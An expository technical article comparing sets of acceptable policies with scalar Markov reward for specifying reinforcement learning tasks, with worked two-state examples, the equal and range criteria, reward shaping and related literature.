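# Specifying Reinforcement Learning Tasks by a Set of Acceptable Policies, Compared with Scalar Reward

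## Background: environments, policies and scalar reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot under a program's control) learns what to do by acting and observing what follows. Designers usually specify the agent's task with a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does at each moment, and the agent tries to maximize the total. A set of acceptable policies, or SOAP, instead specifies a task by listing the policies, or ways of behaving, that count as good, without assigning numbers. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) introduced SOAPs in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* to study which tasks ordinary reward functions can express, and they proved that there are tasks no such function can express.

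The proofs use only a small part of reinforcement learning theory, mainly ways to calculate how often an agent takes each action.

### Environments and policies

An environment is a Markov decision process without its reward function. Abel and colleagues call this a controlled Markov process. It consists of finite sets of states and actions, a start state, a discount factor (explained below) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. For a robot on a slippery grid, the states are the cells, the actions are the four directions, and the transition probabilities include the chance that the robot slides sideways.

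A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so an agent that returns to a state takes the same action again. A stochastic policy assigns each state a fixed probability distribution over actions, so the agent may take a different action when it returns. SOAPs contain only deterministic policies, and "policy" without an adjective means a deterministic one.

An environment has finitely many deterministic policies, but the number grows fast because the designer can combine any choice of action in one state with any choice in the others. Two states and two actions give four policies, and ten states and four actions give 4¹⁰, a little over a million.

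### Markov reward and start-state value

A Markov reward function returns one number for the current state, for the current state and action, or for the current state, action and next state. The number does not depend on earlier history except through what the state records. A designer can therefore reward an agent for turning left at a particular corner, but making that reward depend on whether the agent also turned left at the previous corner requires a state that includes the previous turn.

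Abel and colleagues give several reasons for studying only Markov reward functions. These functions are standard in reinforcement learning, and economists, psychologists and biologists also tend to use reward to represent the immediate worth of a state of affairs. Rewards that depend on history are hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. After ten steps, an agent with two actions could have taken any of 1,024 action sequences.

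To turn a stream of rewards into a single score, the theory discounts them. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps after the start counts for γᵗ of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward seven steps away counts for a little under half. As long as γ is below 1, the total stays finite even if the agent runs forever. The start-state value of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that the policy earns from the start state:

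V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over the chance events in the environment. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher start-state value. Policies can tie, so an environment with a given reward function can have several optimal policies.

Abel and colleagues judge a policy from one start state. They point out that this also covers agents that may begin in different places, because a designer who wants an average over several starting points can add an initial state from which every action leads to those points with the right probabilities. Requiring good behaviour from every state at once is stricter, and they leave it aside for simplicity.

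### Value as a dot product

The formula for V(π) runs step by step through time. Regrouping it by state and action makes it much easier to work with. For each pair of a state s and an action a, let

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. A visit at the start counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, and so on. Listing these numbers for all pairs gives the visitation vector of the policy. Many authors call it an occupancy measure, and some, such as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rescale it so that its entries describe relative frequencies. Without that rescaling, the entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

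The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. So

V(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a)

and swapping the order of the two sums gives

V(π) = Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) ρ(s, a) = R · ρ.

The start-state value is the dot product of the rewards and the visitation vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Reordering the infinite sum to get this form is valid because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The formula also covers rewards that depend on the next state, because replacing R(s, a, s′) with its average over the possible next states leaves the value of every policy unchanged.

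This identity separates the reward R, which the designer chooses, from ρ, which the environment and the policy determine. Value is therefore linear in reward. Doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy. With γ = 0.9, adding 3 to every reward adds 30 to the value of every policy and doesn't change their order. The requirement that policy π have a higher value than policy π′ becomes R · (ρ − ρ′) > 0, which is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

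Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) observe in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that dividing each entry of the visitation vector by the total for its state recovers the policy's action probabilities. This works only for states the agent visits. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches have the same visitation vector, so no reward function can give them different start-state values.

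Karwowski and colleagues state that the visitation vectors of all policies, including stochastic ones, form the convex hull of the deterministic policies' vectors. Every stochastic policy's vector is therefore a weighted average of deterministic policies' vectors, and its value is the same weighted average of their values. Since an average cannot exceed the largest value in it, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and letting the agent randomize never raises the best achievable value.

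### Two states, four policies

The main counterexample of Abel and colleagues uses an environment small enough to work out by hand. It has two states, and the agent starts in the first and alternates between them forever. In each state it can take action 1 or action 2, but the choice does not affect where it goes next. A reward that depended only on the state would therefore give all four policies the same value, so only rewards attached to the actions can distinguish them.

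A policy's subscripts give its actions in order, so π12 takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The other policies are π11, π21 and π22.

Take a discount factor of 0.9. The agent is in the first state at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the discounted number of visits there is

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.263.

The agent is in the second state at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which gives 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.737. The two values add up to 10, as they must. The first state gets slightly more weight only because the agent visits it first.

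If the reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 in both states, each policy's value is the sum of the visits on which it takes action 1.

| Policy | First state, action 1 | First state, action 2 | Second state, action 1 | Second state, action 2 | Start-state value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | 0 | 10 |
| π12 | 5.263 | 0 | 0 | 4.737 | 5.263 |
| π21 | 0 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 0 | 4.737 |
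| π22 | 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | 0 |

The four middle columns are the visitation vectors, which don't depend on the reward, so a different reward function changes only the last column. For instance, if action 2 in the second state had a reward of 3 instead of 0, the return of π12 would be 5.263 + 3 × 4.737 ≈ 19.474, the highest of the four.

An agent that chooses its action by a fair coin toss in each state has the visitation vector (2.632, 2.632, 2.368, 2.368) and a value of 5 under the original reward. The visitation vectors of all the stochastic policies fill a rectangle with the four deterministic policies at its corners. π11 and π22 are at diagonally opposite corners, as are π12 and π21.

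### Policy improvement

If a policy is suboptimal in at least one state, changing its action in a single state can improve it without lowering the value of any state.

The value of a state is the expected discounted reward from that state onward. Suppose that in some state the agent would do better by taking a different action once and then returning to its old policy. The same change helps on every later visit, so the agent does better still by switching permanently. No other state's value falls, because an agent that starts elsewhere either never reaches the changed state, so its expected reward is unchanged, or reaches it and does better from there.

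In the two-state example, π22 earns nothing. Taking action 1 once in the first state gains 1. Switching to action 1 permanently in that state gives π12, which earns this gain on every visit, for a discounted total of 5.263. Making the same switch in the second state adds 4.737 and gives π11, which has a value of 10. Switching the second state first also leads to π11, through π21. In any environment, the rise in start-state value from changing the action in one state equals the one-time gain multiplied by the new policy's discounted visits to that state.

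That product is zero if the agent never reaches the state. Improving a policy in an unreachable state raises that state's value but doesn't change the start state's value, so a policy can be better than another in some states and worse in none without being better from the start state.

Starting from any policy, repeated single-state improvements must end at a policy that is optimal in every state, because there are finitely many policies and no improvement leads back to an earlier one. Abel and colleagues base their method for constructing reward functions on these sequences of improvements.

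### The reward hypothesis, and two jobs for reward

Reinforcement learning relies heavily on reward to define goals. The reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar signal (a single number received at each step). *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces the hypothesis to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004. Whether every task fits a reward function is still disputed.

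Designers use reward for two purposes, which makes the dispute easy to confuse. One is to define the task, since the rewards determine which policies count as best. The other is to help the agent learn, through rewards along the way that Abel and colleagues, following Jonathan Sorg, call bread crumbs.

Rewards added to help an agent learn chess can change which behaviour is optimal. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture for a course at the University of Edinburgh, Abel and Herrmann (2025) begin with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. This defines the task well enough, but a beginner may play many games before it learns anything from such a rare signal. They therefore add small rewards for captures: 0.1 for a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. Without discounting, an agent that takes the queen, both bishops and all eight pawns collects 1.7 from those captures,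 so a long draw with them scores higher than a quick win without captures.

Extra reward can be added to guide learning without changing which policies are optimal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this holds if the extra reward takes the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, Φ is any function that scores states, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. Over a whole run, the discounted score of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ of the start state remains. This shifts every policy's start-state value by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

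*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) starts from the finding that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, its designer can benefit from giving it goals different from the designer's own. A reward function can therefore be a poor description of what the designer wants and still produce a better result than an accurate one.

Abel and colleagues deal with the first job and defer the second to later work. By their definition, a reward function captures a task if it gives the right start-state values to the right policies. The definition does not depend on how quickly an agent would learn from those rewards, or whether it would find a good policy at all.

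## What a set of acceptable policies says, and what it leaves open

Checking whether a reward function captures a task requires a description of the task that doesn't already use reward. Abel and colleagues arrive at one through a thought experiment. Alice is a designer with a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent who maximizes whatever reward he receives. Alice can't give Bob the task directly, so she has to write a reward function for him to learn from.

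### Alice's task and Bob's reward

Abel and colleagues note that Alice may think of her task in many forms, such as an instruction in English ("balance this pole"), an imagined result like any winning position on a chess board, or an ordinary reward function. Whichever form she uses, they separate what the task is (the task question) from which signal can convey it to Bob (the expression question).

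"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" treats reward as an answer to the expression question, partly because Alice and Bob may know very different things. Alice may know every detail of the environment and use that knowledge to define the task. Bob learns only by interacting with the environment and may have no way to represent the task as she does. Her reward function therefore translates the task into a form that any reward-maximizing agent can use, though it can fail to capture the task she defined.

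Defining tasks separately from reward also avoids circularity, since reward could express every task by definition if a task were just a reward function. If tasks were defined in English, reward might fail to express one merely because English and reward work at different levels of abstraction, and we would learn little about reward. Abel and colleagues therefore define tasks through comparisons between ways of behaving, which are precise enough for proofs and contain no rewards.

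Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the same division with terms from linguistics. They treat rewards as the syntax of a goal and preferences over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward doesn't change the goal's meaning because the order of the policies stays the same. On this account, a SOAP is a very simple preference that sorts policies into good and bad without ranking them within either group.

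### The definition

Let Π be the set of all deterministic policies in an environment. A SOAP is a set G with

G ⊆ Π and G ≠ ∅.

The policies in G are good, and all the others are bad. Alice may use the transition probabilities to decide which policies belong in G, but the definition itself needs only the states and actions.

G must be non-empty, which rules out a task at which every agent fails. G may contain all of Π, in which case no agent can fail. In the two-state example, the SOAP {π12, π21} accepts only the policies that use each action in exactly one state. No Markov reward function captures this task.

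Reinforcement learning researchers often identify a task with its optimal policy, as Ng, Harada and Russell did in their work on reward shaping. A SOAP with a single member, {π*}, expresses such a task, and larger sets express tasks for which several policies are acceptable.

Abel and colleagues wanted a notion of task that also covers suboptimal behaviour. They illustrate the need with a small grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The grid has one flag cell and one fire cell, and entering either ends the run. "Reach the flag as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stays at the start forever.

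A SOAP fixes only part of this. If Alice accepts staying at the start, she ranks it equal to reaching the flag, and if she rejects it, she ranks it equal to walking into the fire. To distinguish all three, she needs an ordering with at least three levels.

### Some examples

The strictest SOAP contains only one policy. Because a policy specifies an action for every state, this SOAP restricts even the actions assigned to states the agent never visits. In a 3 × 3 grid where moves always succeed, an agent that starts in the bottom left corner and always moves right visits only the three cells of the bottom row. With four possible actions in each of the other six cells, 4⁶ = 4,096 policies produce this same behaviour. If Alice cares only about what Bob actually does, her SOAP has to include all of them.

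A SOAP can also include policies that have little in common. "Always move in the same direction" accepts four policies on a grid, one for each direction. Abel and colleagues use it as an example of a task that no Markov reward function captures. Their plain-language account gives a similar example, in which a robot may circle a block clockwise or counterclockwise.

Other SOAPs are defined by a standard that policies must meet. The slides *On Tasks and Rewards* include the task of reaching the goal in under ten steps in expectation. Suppose the only obstacle is a jammed door, and a robot can push it in different ways. A policy using a push that works one time in five is acceptable because it takes five steps on average, but one using a push that works one time in twenty averages twenty steps and is not. The acceptable policy will still take ten or more steps about 13% of the time, since its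 first nine pushes all fail with probability 0.8⁹. Alice accepts it because a SOAP classifies policies, not single runs.

### What the set leaves open

A policy is either in the set or not. Under the ten-step standard, a policy that averages four steps and one that averages 9.9 are equally acceptable, while one that averages 10.1 is as unacceptable as one that never arrives. If Alice adopts the equal criterion, a reward function must give all the acceptable policies exactly the same value, whereas the range criterion allows their values to differ.

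The set also does not show why a policy is good. In the two-state example, {π11, π12} contains the policies that take action 1 in the first state. Alice may want action 1 there because it is useful or because action 2 is dangerous, and the set is the same either way.

A set of acceptable policies doesn't include the reason they are acceptable, and that reason matters when the environment changes. Abel and Ho recall a standard animal experiment in which researchers move the water in a maze. A rat that stops going to the old place was pursuing water, but one that keeps going there may only have a habit. If Alice has listed the acceptable routes to the water, her list, like the habit, still leads to the old place, and she has to draw up a new one after the move. If she wrote down "reach the water" and derived the list from that, she can derive a new list from the same goal.

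Sets make requirements easy to combine. Abel and Ho describe a rat that in one situation wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best path for each goal can produce a straight walk to the big cheese that misses both small ones. Intersecting the two best paths also yields nothing, since each path skips one of the small cheeses. But if Alice intersects the set of all policies that collect the big and blue cheeses with the set of all policies that collect the big and pink ones, she gets exactly the policies that collect all three. If no deterministic policy can do that, the intersection is empty and Alice learns that her requirements conflict.

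### Measuring progress

Without numbers, Alice needs another way to tell whether Bob is improving. Abel and colleagues use Bob's greedy policy, which in each state takes the action Bob currently estimates to be best. They measure its distance to the nearest good policy by counting the states in which the two choose different actions. Bob has solved the task when the distance is zero. In their learning experiment, they count only the states that the greedy policy reaches.

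If all nine cells of the 3 × 3 grid count, an agent that moves right in seven cells and up in two is at distance 2 from "always move right". In the either-or task, each bad policy (π11 and π22) is one change away from both good policies.

The measure ranks bad policies by their distance from the good set, although Alice never ranked them. It counts the changes a policy needs, whatever their consequences. One wrong action beside the fire may do far more harm than three pointless detours, but the agent that makes the detours is further from the good set. The distance shows how much of the policy Bob has left to correct, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the policy would do now.

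### Orderings of policies and of trajectories

Alice can add detail by ranking policies. A policy ordering is a partial order on the deterministic policies. For each pair, Alice can state that one policy is better, state that the two are equally good, or leave them uncompared. A reward function realizes the ordering when the policies' start-state values agree with every comparison she made. In the grid with the fire, she can rank the policies that reach the flag above those that stay at the start, and rank both above those that walk into the fire.

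Under the equal criterion, a SOAP is a policy ordering with two levels. The either-or task becomes π12 = π21, π12 > π11 and π12 > π22, with no comparison between π11 and π22.

Abel and colleagues also consider rankings of single runs. A trajectory of length N is a sequence of N state–action pairs starting from the start state, and a trajectory ordering is a partial order on the trajectories of one fixed length. A reward function realizes the ordering when the trajectories' discounted sums of reward over the N steps agree with it. Alice could rank runs that safely reach the goal in under thirty steps first, runs that only reach a subgoal in under twenty steps second, and all other runs last.

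A trajectory ordering can make distinctions that a policy ordering cannot. On a slippery grid, the same policy may produce a safe run one time and a disastrous run another, and Alice can rank the safe run higher. She can also rank runs that no deterministic policy would produce. In the two-state example, an agent might take action 1 on its first visit to the first state and action 2 on its second. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so a SOAP cannot describe this behaviour.

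Abel and colleagues chose SOAPs and the two kinds of ordering as concrete templates that range from simple to very detailed. They do not claim that these cover everything people might want from an agent.

### The cost of listing policies

Each policy is either in a SOAP or out of it, so an environment with n policies has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty SOAPs, which soon becomes too many to list as n grows. The two-state example has four policies and therefore 15 SOAPs: four with one member, six with two, four with three, and one with all four.

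| States | Actions | Rewards to choose | Policies | Possible SOAPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 81 | 2⁸¹ − 1, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits |

The third column gives the number of rewards, one for each state-action pair. This number grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas the number of policies grows exponentially. Specifying an arbitrary SOAP takes one yes-or-no entry per policy. Four states and three actions require 81 entries, but thirty states and four actions require about 10¹⁸, compared with 120 rewards.

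A small set is easier to specify, because Alice can list the acceptable policies, and any policy she leaves out is unacceptable. "Always move in the same direction" allows only four policies on a grid of any size. Millions of policies may meet the ten-step standard, so Alice practically has to state the condition and test policies against it. Testing one policy is fairly easy, since its expected number of steps can be found by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state.

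The problem is worse for trajectory orderings. With four actions, an agent can take 4³⁰ action sequences in thirty steps, again about 10¹⁸, no matter how few states the grid has. The task about the goal and the subgoal is usable only because Alice can describe it in a sentence.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) loosens the format by letting the designer name a set of good policies and a separate set of bad ones, and by allowing stochastic policies in both. Alice can then leave a policy unclassified if she has no opinion about it. The paper also describes good sets by a condition, which a policy meets when each of several discounted sums of reward reaches its own minimum. Little research has examined how long a description a preference needs, as Abel and Ho point out, even though that length determines whether anyone could write the preference down.

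### Should a task rank every policy?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that a task should be an ordering of all policies, including stochastic ones. They reason that training rarely finds an optimal policy in complex environments such as robotics, so a designer also needs the reward function to correctly rank the suboptimal policies that training might produce.

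In the two-state example, suppose Alice's SOAP is {π11}. The earlier reward function, which gives 1 for action 1 in either state, captures this SOAP and ranks π12 slightly above π21. If she raises the reward for action 1 in the second state to 2, π11 is still the best, now at 14.737, so the new function also captures the SOAP, but it ranks π21 (9.474) well above π12 (5.263). If π21 is dangerous and training stops short of the optimum, Alice has good reason to prefer the original reward function, but her SOAP gives her no basis for choosing it.

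Skalse and Abate also object that equating a task with a single desired policy makes expressivity trivial, because a reward of 1 when the agent follows the policy and 0 otherwise makes any deterministic policy optimal. This is a fair criticism of {π*} as a general account of tasks. It applies less to larger SOAPs, since even the either-or task, which has only two acceptable policies, cannot be expressed by any reward function.

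In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying objectives. Like Skalse and Abate, they require each objective to rank every pair of policies, with ties allowed, and argue that an objective that orders policies correctly is more likely to be a useful training signal than one that only has the right optimum.

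A defender of SOAPs can reply that some designers care only about passing a standard. Suppose Alice needs a lift controller that keeps the average wait under thirty seconds, and she tests every controller before installing it. If one averages 31 seconds and another averages five minutes, she sends both back for more work. She needs only two grades, good and bad, and a finer ranking would add distinctions she doesn't care about. The economist Herbert Simon called settling for what is good enough "satisficing", and Abel and Ho include it in their list of languages for goals.

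Skalse and Abate's own MaxSat objective supports this reply. It uses several reward functions, each with a threshold, and ranks policies only by how many thresholds they reach. With a single threshold, every policy either passes or fails, and this two-level ranking is a complete ordering by their definition. They prove that no scalar Markov reward function reproduces a MaxSat ordering if some policies reach a threshold and others miss it.

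So the disagreement is mostly about whether the ties in a SOAP reflect indifference, rather than whether a task should rank all policies. If Alice is indifferent among the policies that fail, her SOAP already ranks everything she wants ranked. If she thinks some failures are worse but hasn't said which, her specification is unfinished, and Skalse and Abate are right to ask for the missing rankings.

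In practice, this indifference depends on Alice being able to throw a failed policy away. The workshop can do that with a lift controller. Someone who trains a robot in a real kitchen usually can't, because the robot breaks things while learning, and some failures do more damage than others. A policy ordering would suit that task better, even a partial one that separates only the worst failures from the rest.

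## When a reward function captures a set of acceptable policies

Once Alice has chosen a set G of acceptable policies, she needs a reward function that conveys it to Bob. Abel and colleagues give two criteria for whether a reward function captures G. Even in the two-state example, some sets can be captured under one criterion but not the other.

### The equal and range criteria

Under the equal criterion, a reward function realizes G when the start-state values satisfy

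V(g) = V(g′) > V(b)

for all policies g and g′ in G and every policy b outside it. The good policies share the highest value, so G is exactly the set of optimal deterministic policies. The range criterion drops the equation and keeps the inequality:

V(g) > V(b)

for every g in G and every b outside it. Abel and colleagues also put this in terms of a tolerance: for some ε ≥ 0, every good policy comes within ε of the best value and every bad policy falls further short. Setting ε to 0 gives the equal criterion, so a reward function that meets the equal criterion also meets the range criterion.

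Neither criterion constrains how the bad policies compare with one another. The reward function can realize G whether they all tie or one is far worse than the rest.

An agent that fully maximizes reward behaves acceptably under both criteria, because no policy outside G can have the highest value. Under the equal criterion, Bob could end up with any of the good policies. The range criterion allows rewards that favour a single good policy, in which case the others matter only if Bob falls short of the maximum.

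Abel and colleagues treat the equal criterion as the standard one because it is a special case of a policy ordering. That is a weak reason to prefer it, since a policy ordering can also express the range criterion if Alice ranks every good policy above every bad one and leaves the good policies uncompared. Abel and Ho use the range inequality when they describe the same work.

### Anything except π22

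The SOAP {π11, π12, π21} meets one of the two criteria but not the other. Suppose an agent passes two checkpoints in turn, and at each one action 1 does a safety check and action 2 skips it. Alice accepts any policy that does the check at one or both checkpoints.

A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 realizes this SOAP under the range criterion. The values are 10 for π11, 5.263 for π12, 4.737 for π21 and 0 for π22, so every good policy has a higher value than π22, the only bad policy.

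No reward function realizes it under the equal criterion. Let d₁ be the reward for action 1 minus the reward for action 2 in the first state, and let d₂ be the same difference in the second state. Policies that differ in only one state differ in value by that state's discounted visits times its d:

V(π11) − V(π21) = 5.263 d₁

V(π11) − V(π12) = 4.737 d₂

V(π12) − V(π22) = 5.263 d₁

If π11 ties with π21, the first line gives d₁ = 0. The third line then gives π22 the same value as π12, so when all three good policies tie, π22 ties with them. This happens because the reward for a check at one checkpoint cannot depend on what the agent does at the other, so a check that adds no value for an agent that also checks elsewhere still adds none if the agent skips the other check.

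The argument works only if π11 is optimal along with π12 and π21. In their appendix, Abel and colleagues mistakenly write that any rewards that give π12 and π21 the same value also give π22 that value. For example, rewards of 0.9 for action 1 in the first state, 1 for action 1 in the second and 0 for action 2 in either state give π12 and π21 a value of 4.737 each, but π22 gets 0 and π11 gets 9.474. In the main text, they correctly assume that all three good policies are optimal.

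The same equations limit how close Alice can bring the good policies to a tie. Making both checks earns the sum of what the two checks earn separately, so π11 beats the worst good policy by at least as much as that policy beats π22. The worst good policy can therefore be at most halfway from π22 to the optimum in value, although Abel and colleagues describe the good policies in a range realization as near-optimal.

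### Comparing values only at the start state

Both criteria compare policies from the start state. Abel and colleagues note that many tasks that reward cannot express in this way, including the either-or task, remain inexpressible under the stricter rule that every good policy must beat every bad one from all states. Taken literally, the stricter rule cannot make any more tasks expressible, because it still requires every good policy to beat every bad one from the start state.

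If the agent starts in the second state instead, the original rewards give π11 a value of 10, π12 4.737, π21 5.263 and π22 0. The order of π12 and π21 reverses, but both stay above π22, so the rewards still capture "anything except π22" under the range criterion. However, changing the start state can break a tie. Rewards of 0.9 and 1 give π12 and π21 equal values from the first state, but values of 4.263 and 5.263 from the second.

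The all-state rule fails on some ordinary tasks where the agent can't go back. Suppose a robot leaves a building by one of two doors and never returns, and Alice accepts only the left door. A reward for using the left door captures this when policies are compared from the start state. But if two policies choose different doors and act identically outside, they have the same value for a robot that is already outside, whatever the rewards are, so the acceptable one cannot be strictly better there.

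A looser rule would require a good policy to be at least as good as every bad one in every state and strictly better in at least one. This would handle the doors example and let Alice express a preference about a state the agent never reaches from the start. A reward function still could not capture the either-or task.

### Policies that are neither good nor bad

Miura allows Alice to leave some policies unclassified. A reward function then realizes her good set G and bad set B if every policy in G is optimal and no policy in B is. Miura also uses a weaker definition, in which every good policy must have a value of at least some threshold c and every bad policy a value below c. A reward function that meets the first definition also meets the second, because Alice can set c to the optimal value. A reward function that meets the second may not meet the first, and Miura notes that this is essentially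 the difference between the equal and range criteria.

Alice can shorten her list by leaving some policies unclassified. For example, 4,096 grid policies follow the bottom row, and she can name just one of them as good because the others automatically get the same value.

Leaving some policies unjudged can also make a set easier to realize. Suppose Alice accepts π12 and π21, rejects π22 and has no opinion about π11. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 meets the threshold version with a threshold of 4, because the good policies have values of 5.263 and 4.737 and π22 has a value of 0. But π11 has a value of 10, so if Bob maximizes reward, he ends up with the one policy Alice never judged. This cannot happen with an ordinary SOAP, where every policy outside G is bad.

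The stricter version reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If Alice accepts only π11 and rejects only π22, a reward of 1 for action 1 in the first state and 0 for everything else makes π11 optimal and π22 suboptimal. It also makes π12 optimal, so Bob may choose π12. Alice can safely leave a policy unclassified if she wouldn't mind Bob using it, but not just because she hasn't examined it.

### Requiring only that Bob end up with an acceptable policy

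If Alice cares only about the policy Bob finally adopts, a weaker condition than either criterion is enough. Every policy he might choose must be acceptable, but an acceptable policy need not be optimal or even score well. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study this condition in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*. Their agent may choose any deterministic policy whose value is less than ε below the best, where ε > 0, and the designer must make sure all such policies are admissible, their term for acceptable. They mostly consider cases where each state has a set of allowed actions, and a policy is admissible if it takes only allowed actions in the states it visits.

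Alice can meet this demand by choosing one acceptable policy and rewarding each of its actions. For the either-or task, she can give a reward of 1 for action 1 in the first state and for action 2 in the second, and 0 otherwise. Then π12 has a value of 10, π11 has 5.263, π22 has 4.737 and π21 has 0. If Bob comes within 4.7 of the best value, he must be using π12, which is acceptable. This works even though no reward function captures the either-or task under the equal or range criterion.

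But these rewards give π21 the lowest value of all, even though Alice likes it just as much as π12. If Bob can't manage π12, the rewards discourage him from following π21, the other acceptable policy.

Because the demand is so easy to meet, Banihashem and colleagues focus on how much an existing reward function must change to meet it. The designer wants to keep the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards as small as possible, while the agent still performs well under the old one. They prove that an optimal solution exists whenever the admissible set is non-empty.

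Suppose Alice now forbids action 1 in the second state, starting from the original rewards of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Bob may choose any policy whose value is less than 2.368 below the best. The second state gets 4.737 discounted visits, so to rule out action 1 there, the reward for action 2 must be at least 0.5 higher. It is currently 1 lower, so the difference must change by 1.5. Splitting this evenly between the two actions alters the rewards least. The reward for action 1 falls from 1 to 0.25, and the reward for action 2 rises from 0 to 0.75. The best policy is then π12, with a value of 8.816, and π11 drops to 6.447, just outside Bob's tolerance.

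This calculation is easy because actions in the two-state example don't affect where the agent goes, so Alice can treat each state separately. In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating the minimum cost to within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of state-action pairs is NP-hard. The admissible set may contain exponentially many policies, and the designer must find the one with the lowest cost to promote.

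*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) uses a related requirement called invariance. A teacher replaces the original reward function with one that is easier to learn from, and every policy that is optimal under the new rewards must also be optimal under the original ones. The teacher also chooses which of the original optimal policies must stay optimal. If the teacher chooses only one, the others may become suboptimal, but choosing all of them means the new rewards must realize the original optimal set under the equal criterion.

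The original reward function always satisfies this requirement, but an arbitrary SOAP may have no reward function to start from. Devidze accepts a smaller set of optimal policies in exchange for simpler rewards. In one test, an agent crosses a grid of 49 cells, and the original function rewards only a single action in the goal cell. Devidze's method can add rewards in a limited number of other cells, such as five, and selects those that help learning most. Potential-based shaping keeps the whole optimal set but typically gives most cells a reward, which makes the result harder for a person to read and check.

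### From a reward function to its sets

Going in the other direction is always possible. Every reward function has exactly one set of optimal deterministic policies, and it realizes that set under the equal criterion. It also realizes a family of sets under the range criterion, which Alice can find by choosing a threshold and accepting every policy whose value is at least that high. With the original rewards of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, the thresholds give four sets:

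| Threshold | Accepted policies |
|---|---|
| Above 5.263, up to 10 | π11 |
| Above 4.737, up to 5.263 | π11, π12 |
| Above 0, up to 4.737 | π11, π12, π21 |
| 0 or below | all four |

Lowering the threshold only adds policies, so each set contains the sets with higher thresholds. Policies with equal values always join at the same threshold, so a reward function produces one set for each distinct value among the policies.

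Raising the reward for action 1 in the second state to 2 puts π21 ahead of π12. This changes the second set to {π11, π21} but leaves the first unchanged. The two reward functions are therefore interchangeable if Alice uses only the equal criterion, but they give her different choices under the range criterion.

### Many reward functions, one set

The two-state example allows infinitely many reward functions, but the set of optimal policies depends only on whether d₁ and d₂ are each positive, zero or negative. These nine combinations give nine possible optimal sets. For example, if d₁ and d₂ are both positive, the optimal set is {π11}.

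Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, preserves the order of all policies. The optimal set and the family of range sets therefore stay the same, and Alice only has to adjust her threshold to match.

Rescaling does matter for the agent that Banihashem and colleagues study, because its tolerance ε is fixed. In their version of the either-or task above, π12 leads the next policy by 4.737. Dividing all the rewards by 10 keeps the policies in the same order but shrinks the lead to 0.474, so an agent with a tolerance of 1 may now choose π11, which is bad.

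Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, allows changes that look much more drastic. In the two-state example, if the state score Φ is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, the reward for every action changes by 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 in the first state and by 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 in the second.

| Reward | Original | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| First state, action 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
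| First state, action 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Second state, action 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second state, action 2 | 0 | −2 |

The value of π11 is now 5.263 × 2.8 − 4.737 × 1 = 10, as before. The other three values don't change either, because the additions cancel over the run (5.263 × 1.8 = 4.737 × 2). The shaped rewards capture exactly the same sets, even though the best action in the second state now has a negative reward and the worst action in the first has a positive one. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which Φ is the same in every state. For example, with γ = 0.9, a Φ of −30 everywhere adds 3 to each reward.

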